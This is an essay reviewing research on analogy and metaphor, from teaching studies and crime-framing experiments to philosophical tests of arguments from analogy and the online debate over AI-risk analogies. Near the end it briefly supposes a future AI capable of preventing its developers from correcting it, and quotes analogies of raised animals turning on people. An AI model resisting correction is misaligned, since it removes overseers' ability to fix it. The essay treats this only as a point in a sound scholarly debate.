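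As a remedy, Spiro and colleagues propose adding further analogies, each of which corrects a fault in an earlier one. Their main example is how a muscle fibre contracts. Teachers often compare the fibre to a rowing crew, because tiny arms in it pull like oars, but this comparison has several faults that the added analogies are meant to correct.

| Picture | What it gets right | What it gets wrong or leaves out |
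|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms do the pulling | Rowers all pull together, and oars slip through water |
| A turnbuckle (a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together) | The arms pull something attached towards the middle, and can shorten the fibre only so far | There are no separate arms, and nothing shows how far the fibre can stretch |
| Woven finger cuffs, which tighten when you pull | The fibre can stretch only so far | Nothing shows what produces the force |
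| A galley where someone calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms pull at any moment | Nothing shows where the energy comes from |

Students then combine the pictures into one mental image and focus on whichever picture helps answer the question. For example, they would focus on the finger cuffs to think about a muscle at full stretch.

The proposal is sensible, but in 1988 the evidence for it was weak. Spiro and colleagues hadn't completed any formal tests, and relied on their impression that the method worked in informal use. The method is also demanding for students, who have to remember which picture to trust on which point. That may be reasonable for someone who will be treating heart patients, but it is less realistic for someone reading a news story about AI, who might manage two pictures but probably not four.

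### Comparing two cases

The evidence is much stronger for another way of using more than one case, which is to give people two examples of the same pattern and ask what they have in common. This method grew out of an attempt to get students to use the fortress story without a hint. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), students who read a single story gained little from summarising it, reading a statement of the general principle, or seeing a diagram. But students who read two stories with the same pattern and described how they were alike often worked out the principle themselves, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. The statements and diagrams also helped when students read two stories.

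A likely reason is that readers can't tell from a single story which details matter. Someone who reads only about the fortress may remember a clever general. Comparing it with a second story, such as one about firefighters surrounding a blaze, makes the reader drop the general and the fire and keep the idea of small forces converging from many sides.

Comparing cases also helps people learn practical skills. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation to beginners and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same cases separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later called comparison the best-established way to help people apply a pattern to new situations.

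Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, combined 336 tests of learning from 57 experiments on comparing cases. The overall effect size (the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores vary) was 0.50, so the average learner who compared cases did better than about 69% of those who learned in some other way.

The average includes results measured against weak control groups, such as groups that studied nothing at all. The fairest test of comparison itself is against groups that studied the same cases one after the other, and there the effect was 0.37. The effect also faded, from 0.57 on tests given straight after the lesson to 0.22 on tests given on a later day. That is a concern for anyone who wants the public to remember an explanation of AI risk beyond the day they hear it.

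How people made the comparison mattered too.

| What learners did | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Looked only for similarities | 0.68 |
| Looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Received the general principle before comparing | 0.37 |
| Received no principle | 0.47 |
| Received the principle after comparing | 1.18 |

The last figure is striking and fits the idea that people understand a principle better after struggling to find it. But it comes from only 29 tests, and in all of them learners had also looked only for similarities, so the order may not fully explain the result. Several of the largest effects came from one 1998 article by Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford.

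Looking for similarities helps people find the shared pattern, but anyone explaining a risk also needs to show where the source and the target differ, or people will draw false inferences. It might help to let people find the pattern first and discuss the differences afterwards, but Alfieri and colleagues didn't test that order.

Two other meta-analyses looked at school lessons, where analogies usually explain something new in terms of something familiar. *Using Similarities and Differences* combined studies from 1998 to 2008 in which pupils compared or classified things, or used analogies or metaphors. It found an average effect of 0.65, compared with 1.61 in an earlier review. The benefit was larger when the comparison group worked from a textbook than when it had interactive lessons, which suggests that some of the benefit came from making lessons more active. A Turkish meta-analysis,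 *Fen öğretiminde analoji kullanımının akademik başarı ve fen dersine yönelik tutuma etkisi*, covered 54 studies of analogies in science teaching and found an effect of 1.03 on achievement. That effect may be so large partly because the ordinary lessons used for comparison were dull.

### Which conditions have researchers tested?

Researchers who write advice for teachers largely agree on what makes an analogy work. Gray and Holyoak (2021) recommend choosing a source that students understand well, explaining all the correspondences, and not giving students too much else to think about. Their example compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen, where the cooks are ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) and the dishes are proteins. They also mention that the analogy fails for reproduction, since kitchens don't split in two. Spiro and colleagues also recommend drawing analogies from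 more than one source. The evidence for these recommendations varies a good deal.

Gentner and Gentner's results support the idea that an analogy helps people only if they know its source. The support is indirect because they either grouped people by what they already knew about water or examined that knowledge afterwards to explain a failed prediction. A direct test would teach half the participants how reservoirs work before giving everyone the analogy. Still, it is hard to see how people could draw a correct inference from a source they misunderstand, except by luck.

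The tumour experiments are strong evidence that people need to know a comparison is relevant, but the hint didn't include the correspondences between the two cases. Alfieri and colleagues cite work by Lindsey Richland and others, who compared mathematics lessons in different countries and concluded that teachers should point out which parts match. If an equation is like a balance scale, for instance, the equals sign is the pivot and the numbers are the weights. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson also found that giving learners more help with a comparison made them more likely to use what they had learned. But across the 57 experiments, Alfieri and colleagues found no reliable advantage in asking guided questions rather than simply asking learners to compare, or in listing a case's key features in advance. Spelling out the correspondences may matter most when people know too little about the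 unfamiliar subject to work them out alone.

The case for stating how an analogy differs from the mechanism it explains rests mostly on advice. Spiro and colleagues doubt that warning students about the differences is enough, but they didn't compare students who had received a warning with students who hadn't.

The experiments on comparing cases support giving people two examples of the same pattern. People compare the fortress and the firefighters, for instance, to find the pattern they share. This evidence is sometimes taken as support for using several analogies, such as the rowing crew and the finger cuffs, but those have different patterns that students have to keep apart. For AI, using two examples of the same pattern could mean following dog breeding with a second case in which people select for results and get unintended inner workings, such as a school that rewards test scores and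 produces pupils who are good at tests.

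## Do metaphors change what people believe and support?

Someone who calls crime a virus usually wants people to understand it, and also to blame social conditions and support spending on schools and jobs. Researchers call this metaphorical framing, which means using a metaphor to emphasize some causes, judgements or remedies of an issue and not others.

The best-known experiments on metaphorical framing are about crime, and researchers still disagree about what they show. Experiments on other topics have mostly found small effects, and a few metaphors have turned people against the view they were supposed to promote.

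### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked people how an invented city called Addison should reduce crime. Half the participants read a report that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, while the other half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same for everyone and consisted mostly of figures, such as a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years.

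Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast, to predict which remedies each metaphor would suggest. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, while everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If people carry these remedies over to crime, those who read that crime is a virus should propose social reform, and those who read that it is a beast should propose more policing and punishment, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky called enforcement.

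They ran the first experiment with students and four more with people recruited online. In the later experiments they reduced the metaphor to a single word, describing crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city of Addison.

| People recruited | What they did | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | Favoured enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | Read the report with several beast or virus words, then proposed a remedy | 74% | 56% |
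| 347 | Read the one-word version, then proposed a remedy | 59% | 37% |
| 312 | Gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read the report without either word | 51% | 50% |
| 185 | Read the one-word version, then chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 190 | Did the same, but with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

(In the second and third rows, a call for more police counts as enforcement only if the person thought that the job of the police was to catch criminals rather than to deter crime. Without this adjustment, the figures in the second row are 71% and 54%.)

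The experiment with synonyms suggests that thinking about beasts or viruses isn't enough, and that the word has to describe crime. The last experiment suggests that a metaphor works by changing how people read what comes after it. The report went on to say that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could mean different things depending on whether the threat is a beast or a virus. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested the early and late metaphors on separately recruited groups, which may have differed in other ways.

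When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked readers which part of the report had mattered most, only 3% to 15% picked the metaphor, and most of the others picked the crime figures. Leaving out the people who picked the metaphor didn't change the results. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that metaphors influence people covertly. That may be true, but someone the metaphor influenced slightly could still truthfully say that the crime figures mattered more.

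The one-word metaphors changed the share of people favouring enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans and other participants differed by only 8. These estimates are imprecise. The experiment in which people chose what to investigate had 178 usable answers, and the metaphors' true effect could plausibly have been from about 4 to 31 points.

None of the experiments included a literal version of the report, so they can't show whether "beast" made people favour enforcement more, "virus" made them favour it less, or both. The experiment with synonyms comes closest, because its report said only that crime was ravaging the city. About half of those readers favoured enforcement, which is between the results for the two metaphors. But that experiment had different participants, and "ravaging" is itself a metaphor.

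### Crime is a problem

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added the missing comparison, a version that began "Crime is a problem". They suspected that later phrases in the report, such as "succumbed to crime", might also influence readers, so they wrote versions without those phrases.

Participants ranked five policies: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schools and after-school programmes, more welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Steen and colleagues counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement, as a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done.

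They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, 53% of people who had read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

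In two of the experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked people for their views before they read anything about the city. All three versions of the report made people favour enforcement more. In the first American experiment, for example, the average number of enforcement policies among people's top two choices rose from 0.75 to 1.15. The change therefore seemed to come from the news of rising crime rather than from the metaphor. But the earlier question was about crime in the country's ten largest cities, so some of the change may have come from asking about a different place.

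### Is neighbourhood watch a kind of policing?

The argument then turned to how researchers should score the answers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see neighbourhood watch differently. In an earlier survey, 35 people rated the policies from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement) and gave neighbourhood watch an average of 59. In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. They argued that it should therefore count as reform, which fits the virus metaphor.

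The new scoring reversed the result when Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the 350 relevant participants from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 new ones. The virus metaphor had seemed to make people favour enforcement more under the old scoring, but under the new scoring, 34.0% of those who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% for "virus".

The reply is only partly convincing. The metaphor did affect one choice: 32% of people who had read "virus" chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of those who had read "beast", a difference too large to put down to chance. But the overall difference between 34.0% and 29.6% could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only in a model that also accounted for factors such as age and party, and that model had been selected automatically from many possible ones. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also rescored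 Steen and colleagues' data after the original result was known, although they had the new ratings to justify it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment that avoided the problem by asking 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Of those who had read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read "virus". They report a significant effect because more than half of all answers fitted the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two groups, which is the more natural test, falls just short of significance.

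In 2011 the metaphor seemed to matter more than party. By 2015 its estimated effect was only 5 to 7 points, while Republicans favoured enforcement by 10 to 20 points more than other participants.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argue that no literal version could be neutral. When they asked people how severe each description made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" scored about 80. That is a good reason not to treat "problem" as a neutral baseline for the two metaphors. But people explaining an issue often have to choose between a metaphor and plain words, and experiments that include a literal version help them choose.

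Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, translated the original crime report and asked 115 students and graduates how they would reduce crime. Those who had read a version comparing crime to a beast were more likely to propose enforcement. But a quarter of all answers gave equal weight to enforcement and reform, and the difference was significant only when Christmann and Göhring excluded these answers and tested only for a difference in the expected direction. It was not significant when they scored the answers as in the original experiment. They call this a successful replication, but it seems inconclusive. They also found no overall difference between saying that crime is a virus and saying that it is like one.

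The crime metaphors probably have some effect, perhaps about five points when people choose from a list. The differences of around 20 points found in 2011 now look like overestimates.

### What the experiments add up to

Researchers have combined many such experiments in meta-analyses. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphors with literal language and found an average correlation of 0.07 with attitude change, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) discusses this result alongside two later meta-analyses. One covered experiments from 2001 to 2015 and found a correlation of 0.09. The other, from 2019, covered political messages and is the most detailed of the three. The 2024 review, which Thibodeau co-wrote, describes metaphors as only "(slightly)" more persuasive than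 literal language.

The 2019 meta-analysis combined 91 experiments with nearly 35,000 participants. Its average effect size was 0.11, measured the same way as the 0.50 for learning by comparing cases. The average person who read the metaphor was more persuaded than about 54% of those who read the literal version, where 50% would mean no effect. If exactly half the public supported a policy, a metaphor with this effect would raise support to about 54%.

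| Experiments included | Number | Effect size | Support for a policy that would otherwise have 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical wording | 55 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Whole metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Measured beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 61% |
| Measured attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 54% |
| Measured intentions | 10 | 0.10 (not significant) | 54% |

(Some experiments measured more than one outcome. The last column is a rough conversion and assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.)

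Much of the 0.22 effect for whole concepts may have nothing to do with metaphor. In the experiments on wording, researchers changed particular words, for instance by describing politics with "battle" and "attack". In the experiments on concepts, they might give people a news story that treated an election as a game, reporting who was ahead and what tactics each side was using, even if it contained no words from sport. The meta-analysts classed such a story as metaphorical because researchers call this approach the "game frame", and "game" has a more basic meaning outside politics. But a story about who is winning also gives readers different information from a story about tax policy. The effect for wording, which is close to zero at 0.04, is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a metaphor or plain words.

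Metaphors had larger effects on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem and how serious a threat it is, than on attitudes. The difference also appeared in the experiments on wording alone, where the effect was 0.27 on beliefs and 0.03 on attitudes, although only 16 of these experiments measured beliefs. A metaphor may change what people think is causing a problem without changing which policy they support. This fits the idea that people draw inferences from metaphors.

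Metaphors may still affect what people plan to do. The estimated effect on intentions was as large as the one on attitudes, but it came from only ten experiments. None of the 91 experiments measured actual political behavior, such as voting.

Publication bias may have made these averages too high. If experiments that show no effect are harder to publish, the published ones will overstate the effect, especially the small ones, which need a large effect to reach significance. Smaller experiments did report larger effects in this collection. The average was 0.13 in journal articles but only 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference fell just short of significance. However, a standard method estimated that only one experiment was missing, and the pattern of significant results gave no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they reached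 significance. The true average is probably a little below 0.11.

The meta-analysis left out the 2011 crime experiments because they had no literal version, but included the four by Steen and colleagues. Experiments that compare two opposing metaphors can produce larger differences, since each metaphor may move people away from the view they would have formed from a literal description. The pooled figures therefore don't rule out a difference of several points between "beast" and "virus".

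### Which metaphors do better?

Sopory and Dillard found a much larger correlation, 0.42, when the message used a single new metaphor near the beginning and the audience was already familiar with the metaphor's target. This combination is promising, but the figure is probably too high because it comes from searching past experiments for the most favourable conditions. They also considered six explanations of why metaphors persuade, and the results best supported the idea that a metaphor helps people organise the rest of the message. This fits the finding that the metaphor for crime had no effect when it came last.

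Flusberg and colleagues instead recommend extending a metaphor through the whole message and into the choices people face. In one of their experiments, people read that American politicians were either playing political theatre or fighting a battle, then chose between two ways to change the culture in Washington: ending round-the-clock media coverage of politicians, which fits theatre, or making politicians acknowledge their common obligations, which fits battle. When the choices were in plain words, people preferred the one that fitted their metaphor by 7.8 percentage points. When the choices continued the metaphor, with phrases such as "Close the curtain" and "Bring a truce", the advantage rose to 13.4 points. Some of that increase may come from people matching words, because an answer about a truce obviously belongs with a text about a battle. It doesn't necessarily mean that the longer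 metaphor changed their opinion more.

New metaphors don't always make an argument more persuasive. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) compared three versions of an opinion article urging the United Nations to send troops into a war between two invented countries. One version used familiar metaphors, such as a region "trapped" in war, another used newer ones, such as "entangled", and the third used literal words, such as "involved". In experiments with 331 and 301 people, the wording had no direct effect on support for the policy. In a third experiment, registered in advance and run with 608 people, the new metaphors reduced agreement, which averaged 4.89 out of 7, compared with 5.38 for the familiar metaphors and 5.36 for the literal version.

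Ahrens and colleagues also looked for indirect effects. In the second and third experiments, people found the new metaphors more novel, and those who found the wording novel tended to like the article and support the policy. But in the third experiment the new metaphors reduced support overall, so a writer who wants to persuade has little reason to rely on this indirect effect. Readers also didn't find the metaphors very new, rating their novelty at 4.42 out of 7, compared with 3.96 for the literal phrases, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a really surprising comparison would work.

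Researchers also disagree about whether metaphors work better on unfamiliar topics. Flusberg and colleagues think metaphors are especially useful for complex issues that people have no clear picture of. Steen and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants may have understood crime too well to need a metaphor. In 2011, Republicans' answers fitted the crime metaphor only 49% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants, perhaps because Republicans' views on crime were more settled. But Sopory and Dillard's best results came from familiar targets, and readers in Ahrens and colleagues' experiments were no easier to persuade with metaphors even though they knew nothing about the invented war.

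The evidence is too mixed to assume that people's limited knowledge of AI makes them easy to persuade about it. Only a few experiments have tested descriptions of AI itself.

### When a metaphor backfires

People often talk about cancer as a war that patients win or lose. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that this language can reduce people's intentions to take some steps that prevent cancer. A likely reason is that war suggests attacking an enemy, while preventing cancer often means giving something up, such as cigarettes or alcohol. In later experiments, battle metaphors also made people more fatalistic about the disease without making them more vigilant.

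The same metaphor can have different effects. Ahrens and colleagues mention research that links war metaphors for illness both to a more positive view of patients and to depression among patients. Some people reject the metaphor and argue against using it. Such effects could average close to zero even if the metaphor strongly affected some people.

War metaphors can be useful for conveying urgency. Flusberg and colleagues have compared talk of a war against climate change with talk of a race against it, and they report in their 2024 review that war metaphors make an issue seem more urgent. This doesn't contradict the results on cancer, since someone can feel that a disease is urgent and still be unwilling to drink less. An explainer therefore needs to decide what people should do as well as how they should feel. If the aim is to persuade AI companies to slow down, for example, war may be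 a poor metaphor, because slowing down in a war usually helps the enemy.

Very hostile metaphors can backfire. In a 2021 study that Flusberg and colleagues describe, Christopher Hart tested a far-right message against immigration that used violent and dehumanising metaphors, of the kind that describe immigrants as a swarming plague. The message made people's attitudes to immigration more favourable. Readers seem to have noticed what the speaker was trying to do and reacted against it.

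Metaphors can also affect how people judge the speaker, but the evidence is mixed. In some experiments people thought better of speakers who used metaphors, perhaps because they seemed intelligent, while in others people found such speakers less credible. Across the experiments that Sopory and Dillard combined, metaphors had almost no effect on how competent or trustworthy the speaker seemed. A dramatic metaphor is therefore unlikely to make an explainer seem much more credible to an audience that already suspects exaggeration.

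## When does an analogy support a conclusion, and when does it only illustrate one?

Calling crime a virus can change people's views about crime without giving them any reason for the change. The metaphor is not evidence about whether better schools reduce crime, for example. Other comparisons do give reasons. Researchers test drugs on rats because a drug that harms a rat may well harm a person. Philosophers have tried to work out when a comparison counts as evidence, and writers on AI risk have argued about it since at least 2008.

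### One comparison, three uses

Someone who compares AI training to dog breeding may only be explaining a claim they have argued for separately. If they have already described how training works, the comparison only makes it easier to picture. A poor comparison would spoil the explanation but not weaken the argument.

A writer may instead use an analogy to show that something is possible. For example, breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, so selecting for one trait can produce another that nobody wanted. One real case refutes the claim that this never happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens, or that it will happen with AI.

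The most ambitious use of an analogy is as evidence that something is likely. Someone might argue that because breeding has often produced unwanted traits, AI training probably will too. The strength of that argument depends heavily on how similar the two processes are, and in which respects.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogy can also support the conclusion that an idea is worth investigating, which is stronger than "possible" and different from "probable". In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley suggested that electric charges attract and repel with a force that falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does. He had noticed that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter would exert no gravity inside it. The analogy didn't establish the law or give it a probability,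 but it singled out the idea as worth testing.

Listeners can easily read more into a comparison than the speaker intended. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, an online collection of comparisons, warns about analogies that audiences mistake for "load-bearing warrants", the reasons that support a conclusion.

### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy has two premises and a conclusion. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, from 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing the synthetic drug meperidine.

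1. Morphine and meperidine are alike in certain known respects. Their chemical structures are similar, and both make a mouse's tail curl into an S.
2. Morphine also relieves pain.
3. Therefore meperidine relieves pain too, or does something similar.

Tests on animals and eventually on people showed that Schaumann was right. But an argument like his can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have living creatures too. Reid's argument has the same form as Schaumann's, so we can't tell good arguments from bad ones by their form alone.

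Counting similarities doesn't solve the problem either. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share the next one. But there is no fixed way to count properties. Orbiting the sun and receiving its light could count as one similarity or two. Many similarities are also irrelevant to the conclusion, and finding more of them shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

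An argument by analogy can be weaker even when the connected systems it compares match more closely, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so one might argue that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

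### Mountains and seas on the Moon

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to lay out and test these arguments by listing facts about the source and the target side by side and sorting them into three groups, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but not yet known to be true or false of the target. Bartha's *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015) reproduces her simplest example, in which someone who knows the Earth wonders whether people live on the Moon. The table below replaces the question about people with one about mountains and seas.

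| | Earth | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The sun lights it from one side | The same |
| | At sunrise, peaks catch the light before the ground below | Bright points appear ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join it |
| | Seas are broad, smooth and low-lying | It has broad, smooth, low-lying plains |
| Negative analogy | It has air | It has almost no air |
| Neutral analogy | It has mountains | ? |
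| | It has water in its seas | ? |

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the source and target must share some observable properties. Second, in the source, these properties must be causally related to the property the arguer wants to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

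Requiring a known causal link between the properties is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal and kill animals. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal, but the similarities gave him a good reason to do the experiment.

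Bartha's own account, restated in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), allows other links, including statistical ones. It has two requirements. First, the arguer must state clearly how the known similarities are connected to the inferred feature in the source. Second, there must be no obstacle to the same connection in the target, so nothing critical to the connection may be known to be missing there.

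In 1610 Galileo used the bright points to argue that the Moon has mountains. On Earth, high ground catches the sunlight first because light travels in straight lines and the ground is opaque. This is the link Bartha asks for, and it is causal, as Hesse requires. It depends on high, opaque ground and straight rays but not on air, so the argument passes both tests. Galileo then used the geometry to estimate that the highest mountains were four miles high.

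The argument for seas on the Moon looks much the same. On Earth, water collects in low places and gives them a smooth surface, and the Moon has smooth, low plains that astronomers still call seas, though they are old lava. But liquid water on open ground boils away without air pressing down on it, and the Moon has almost no air, so the argument fails both tests.

The Moon's lack of air defeats the argument that it has seas like the Earth's, but doesn't affect the argument that it has mountains. Hesse wrote as if certain properties were essential to a source whatever the argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that what is essential depends on the conclusion. Someone who objects that "the Moon is nothing like the Earth" therefore still has to name a difference that matters to the conclusion they dispute.

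Whether an argument meets Bartha's second requirement also depends on what people know at the time. Galileo didn't know that the Moon lacks air, and he even suggested that some dense substance might surround it. In 1610 the argument for seas on the Moon would have passed, and it would have been reasonable to look for water. Passing the test makes a conclusion worth checking, but an argument can pass more easily when people know less about the subject.

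John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that general tests help much in judging whether an analogy supports its conclusion. He points out that Galileo could have compared the Moon to a person turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face. The support for Galileo's conclusion comes from a fact about the Moon, that the dark patches on it are shadows, and investigating that fact is the way to strengthen the argument. Bartha replies that this works only when people already know the fact that covers both cases. People often use an analogy because they don't know that fact yet, as Schaumann did.

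Bartha seems right about how people use analogies, but Norton's point is useful for checking them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes someone who argues that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. If that risk is enough to justify regulating something, the comparison with cigarettes is unnecessary. If it isn't enough, the speaker has to say what else justifies regulating cigarettes, such as addiction or harm to bystanders, and show that it also applies to AI.

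### Yudkowsky against surface likeness

In a June 2008 blog post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, attacked the reasoning of people who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because brains are also massively parallel and interconnected. He wrote that no law guarantees that two things which share one property will share any other. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the circuit would do it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. The designers could explain why the circuit works to someone who had never heard of an abacus.

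In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky suggested asking how shocked you could justifiably be if a prediction made by analogy proved false. An alchemist who puts lemon glazing on lead, because gold is also yellow, has no right to be shocked when it fails. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but their final calculations were about air and lift, so a failure would have been a real surprise. Yudkowsky allowed that analogy can work in simple cases, such as crossing a river on a second log because the first one held, and in mathematics, where people can prove what they guessed by analogy.

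In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may be causal to someone who knows the right abstractions. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which is irrelevant to carrying them but important to someone choosing what to hang on a wall. On this view, no similarity is deep or shallow in itself, which fits the example of air on the Moon.

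Yudkowsky's main example "has aged poorly", as a later reader commented, because the most capable AI systems today are neural networks. His logical point still holds, since their likeness to brains never proved that they would work. But the likeness was a good reason to keep trying, and he underrated it. It is hard to tell which similarities are superficial before anyone knows how a system works.

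### Barnett against most analogies for AI risk

By 2024 people who worry about AI were using many analogies themselves, and Matthew Barnett's *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) made a similar criticism of them. Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an idea or show that something is possible. He objects to people offering or taking them as evidence about how AI will behave, because they contain almost no information about real AI systems and leave the audience with a detailed picture that nobody has defended.

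Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature could turn on people, but he sees no reason to prefer the more frightening animal when the aim is to show what AI will probably be like.

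Barnett also suspects a double standard. When somebody says AI is just a tool like Google Maps, Cotra answers that people designed Google Maps and wrote its code, but developers don't produce AI systems that way. Barnett agrees that this difference is critical, and he wants people to examine the chimpanzee analogy just as carefully. He thinks anyone who wants a probability should collect all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and see how often the feared outcome occurred.

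People who don't fear AI also make selective comparisons. Some critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns in training text, but objects that this doesn't determine everything the models can do.

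### The replies

Several readers answered that Barnett was judging analogies by their subjects instead of by the points people make with them. One opened a physics textbook at random and found electromagnetic fields compared with shaking strings, a comparison people accept even though fields aren't made of string. Future AI will resemble aliens in some ways and dogs in others, so asking which it resembles more overall is pointless. This is the best of the replies, and Hesse's and Bartha's criteria support it, but it doesn't answer the charge that people choose analogies selectively. Barnett said that in his experience, people on AI risk forums object much more to comparisons with domesticated animals than to comparisons with aliens.

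Another reader defended the chimpanzee analogy, arguing that golden retrievers are the more selective choice because people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for friendliness, while developers do select AI systems for good behaviour. The exchange was more useful than either analogy alone because it raised the question of whether AI training is more like raising a chimpanzee, which leaves most of its inherited dispositions in place, or like breeding, which changes them over generations. People can look for evidence of this in AI systems.

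Critics of analogy also use analogies. Barnett's post describes a future in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and people shape them to fill human roles. A reader objected that this makes AI sound like a child, and that a hidden analogy is worse than an open one because nobody can see what to check. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. That is a fair defence, but the exchange also shows how hard it is to describe future AI without comparing it to something.

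The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies heavily on parables. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky's defenders say that the parables only illustrate arguments he has made in detail elsewhere, which would mean that he has not abandoned his own advice from 2008. If so, the parables neither weaken nor support his case, and the dispute is about whether the detailed arguments are good.

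Some defenders of analogy claim only that disaster is plausible. One noted that seven of the ten people whose analogies Barnett quoted put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less. This answers Barnett only when the speaker makes clear that the analogy is meant to show no more than plausibility. An analogy with chimpanzees can't support a numerical estimate, even one as low as 40%.

The hardest objection for Barnett to answer is that nobody has yet built the AI systems in question. One reader asked how anyone could reason about them without analogies. Archaeologists face a similar difficulty with the odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru, because they can't ask the makers what the marks meant. Potters in Peru today use such marks to tell their own pots from others in a shared kiln, so the ancient potters probably did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that analogy may be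 the only way to reach a conclusion in such cases, although archaeologists dispute this.

But an analogy isn't stronger because we have nothing better. Mill dismissed Reid's argument about the planets because people then knew so little about them, and the same reasoning should make people less confident about AI, whether they expect disaster or safety. Rejecting every analogy for disaster doesn't show that AI is safe.

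Researchers can also study existing AI systems, which Barnett considers an obviously better guide than aliens. One of his critics replied that existing systems may be more misleading, because they seem so similar to future ones that people assume present patterns will continue. Bartha's second requirement shows how that assumption could fail. Developers can correct today's systems partly because those systems aren't capable enough to prevent it. If that limitation is critical to the developers' success, their success doesn't support the conclusion that they could correct a system capable of preventing correction.

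## What do the best-known analogies for AI risk convey, and where do they fail?

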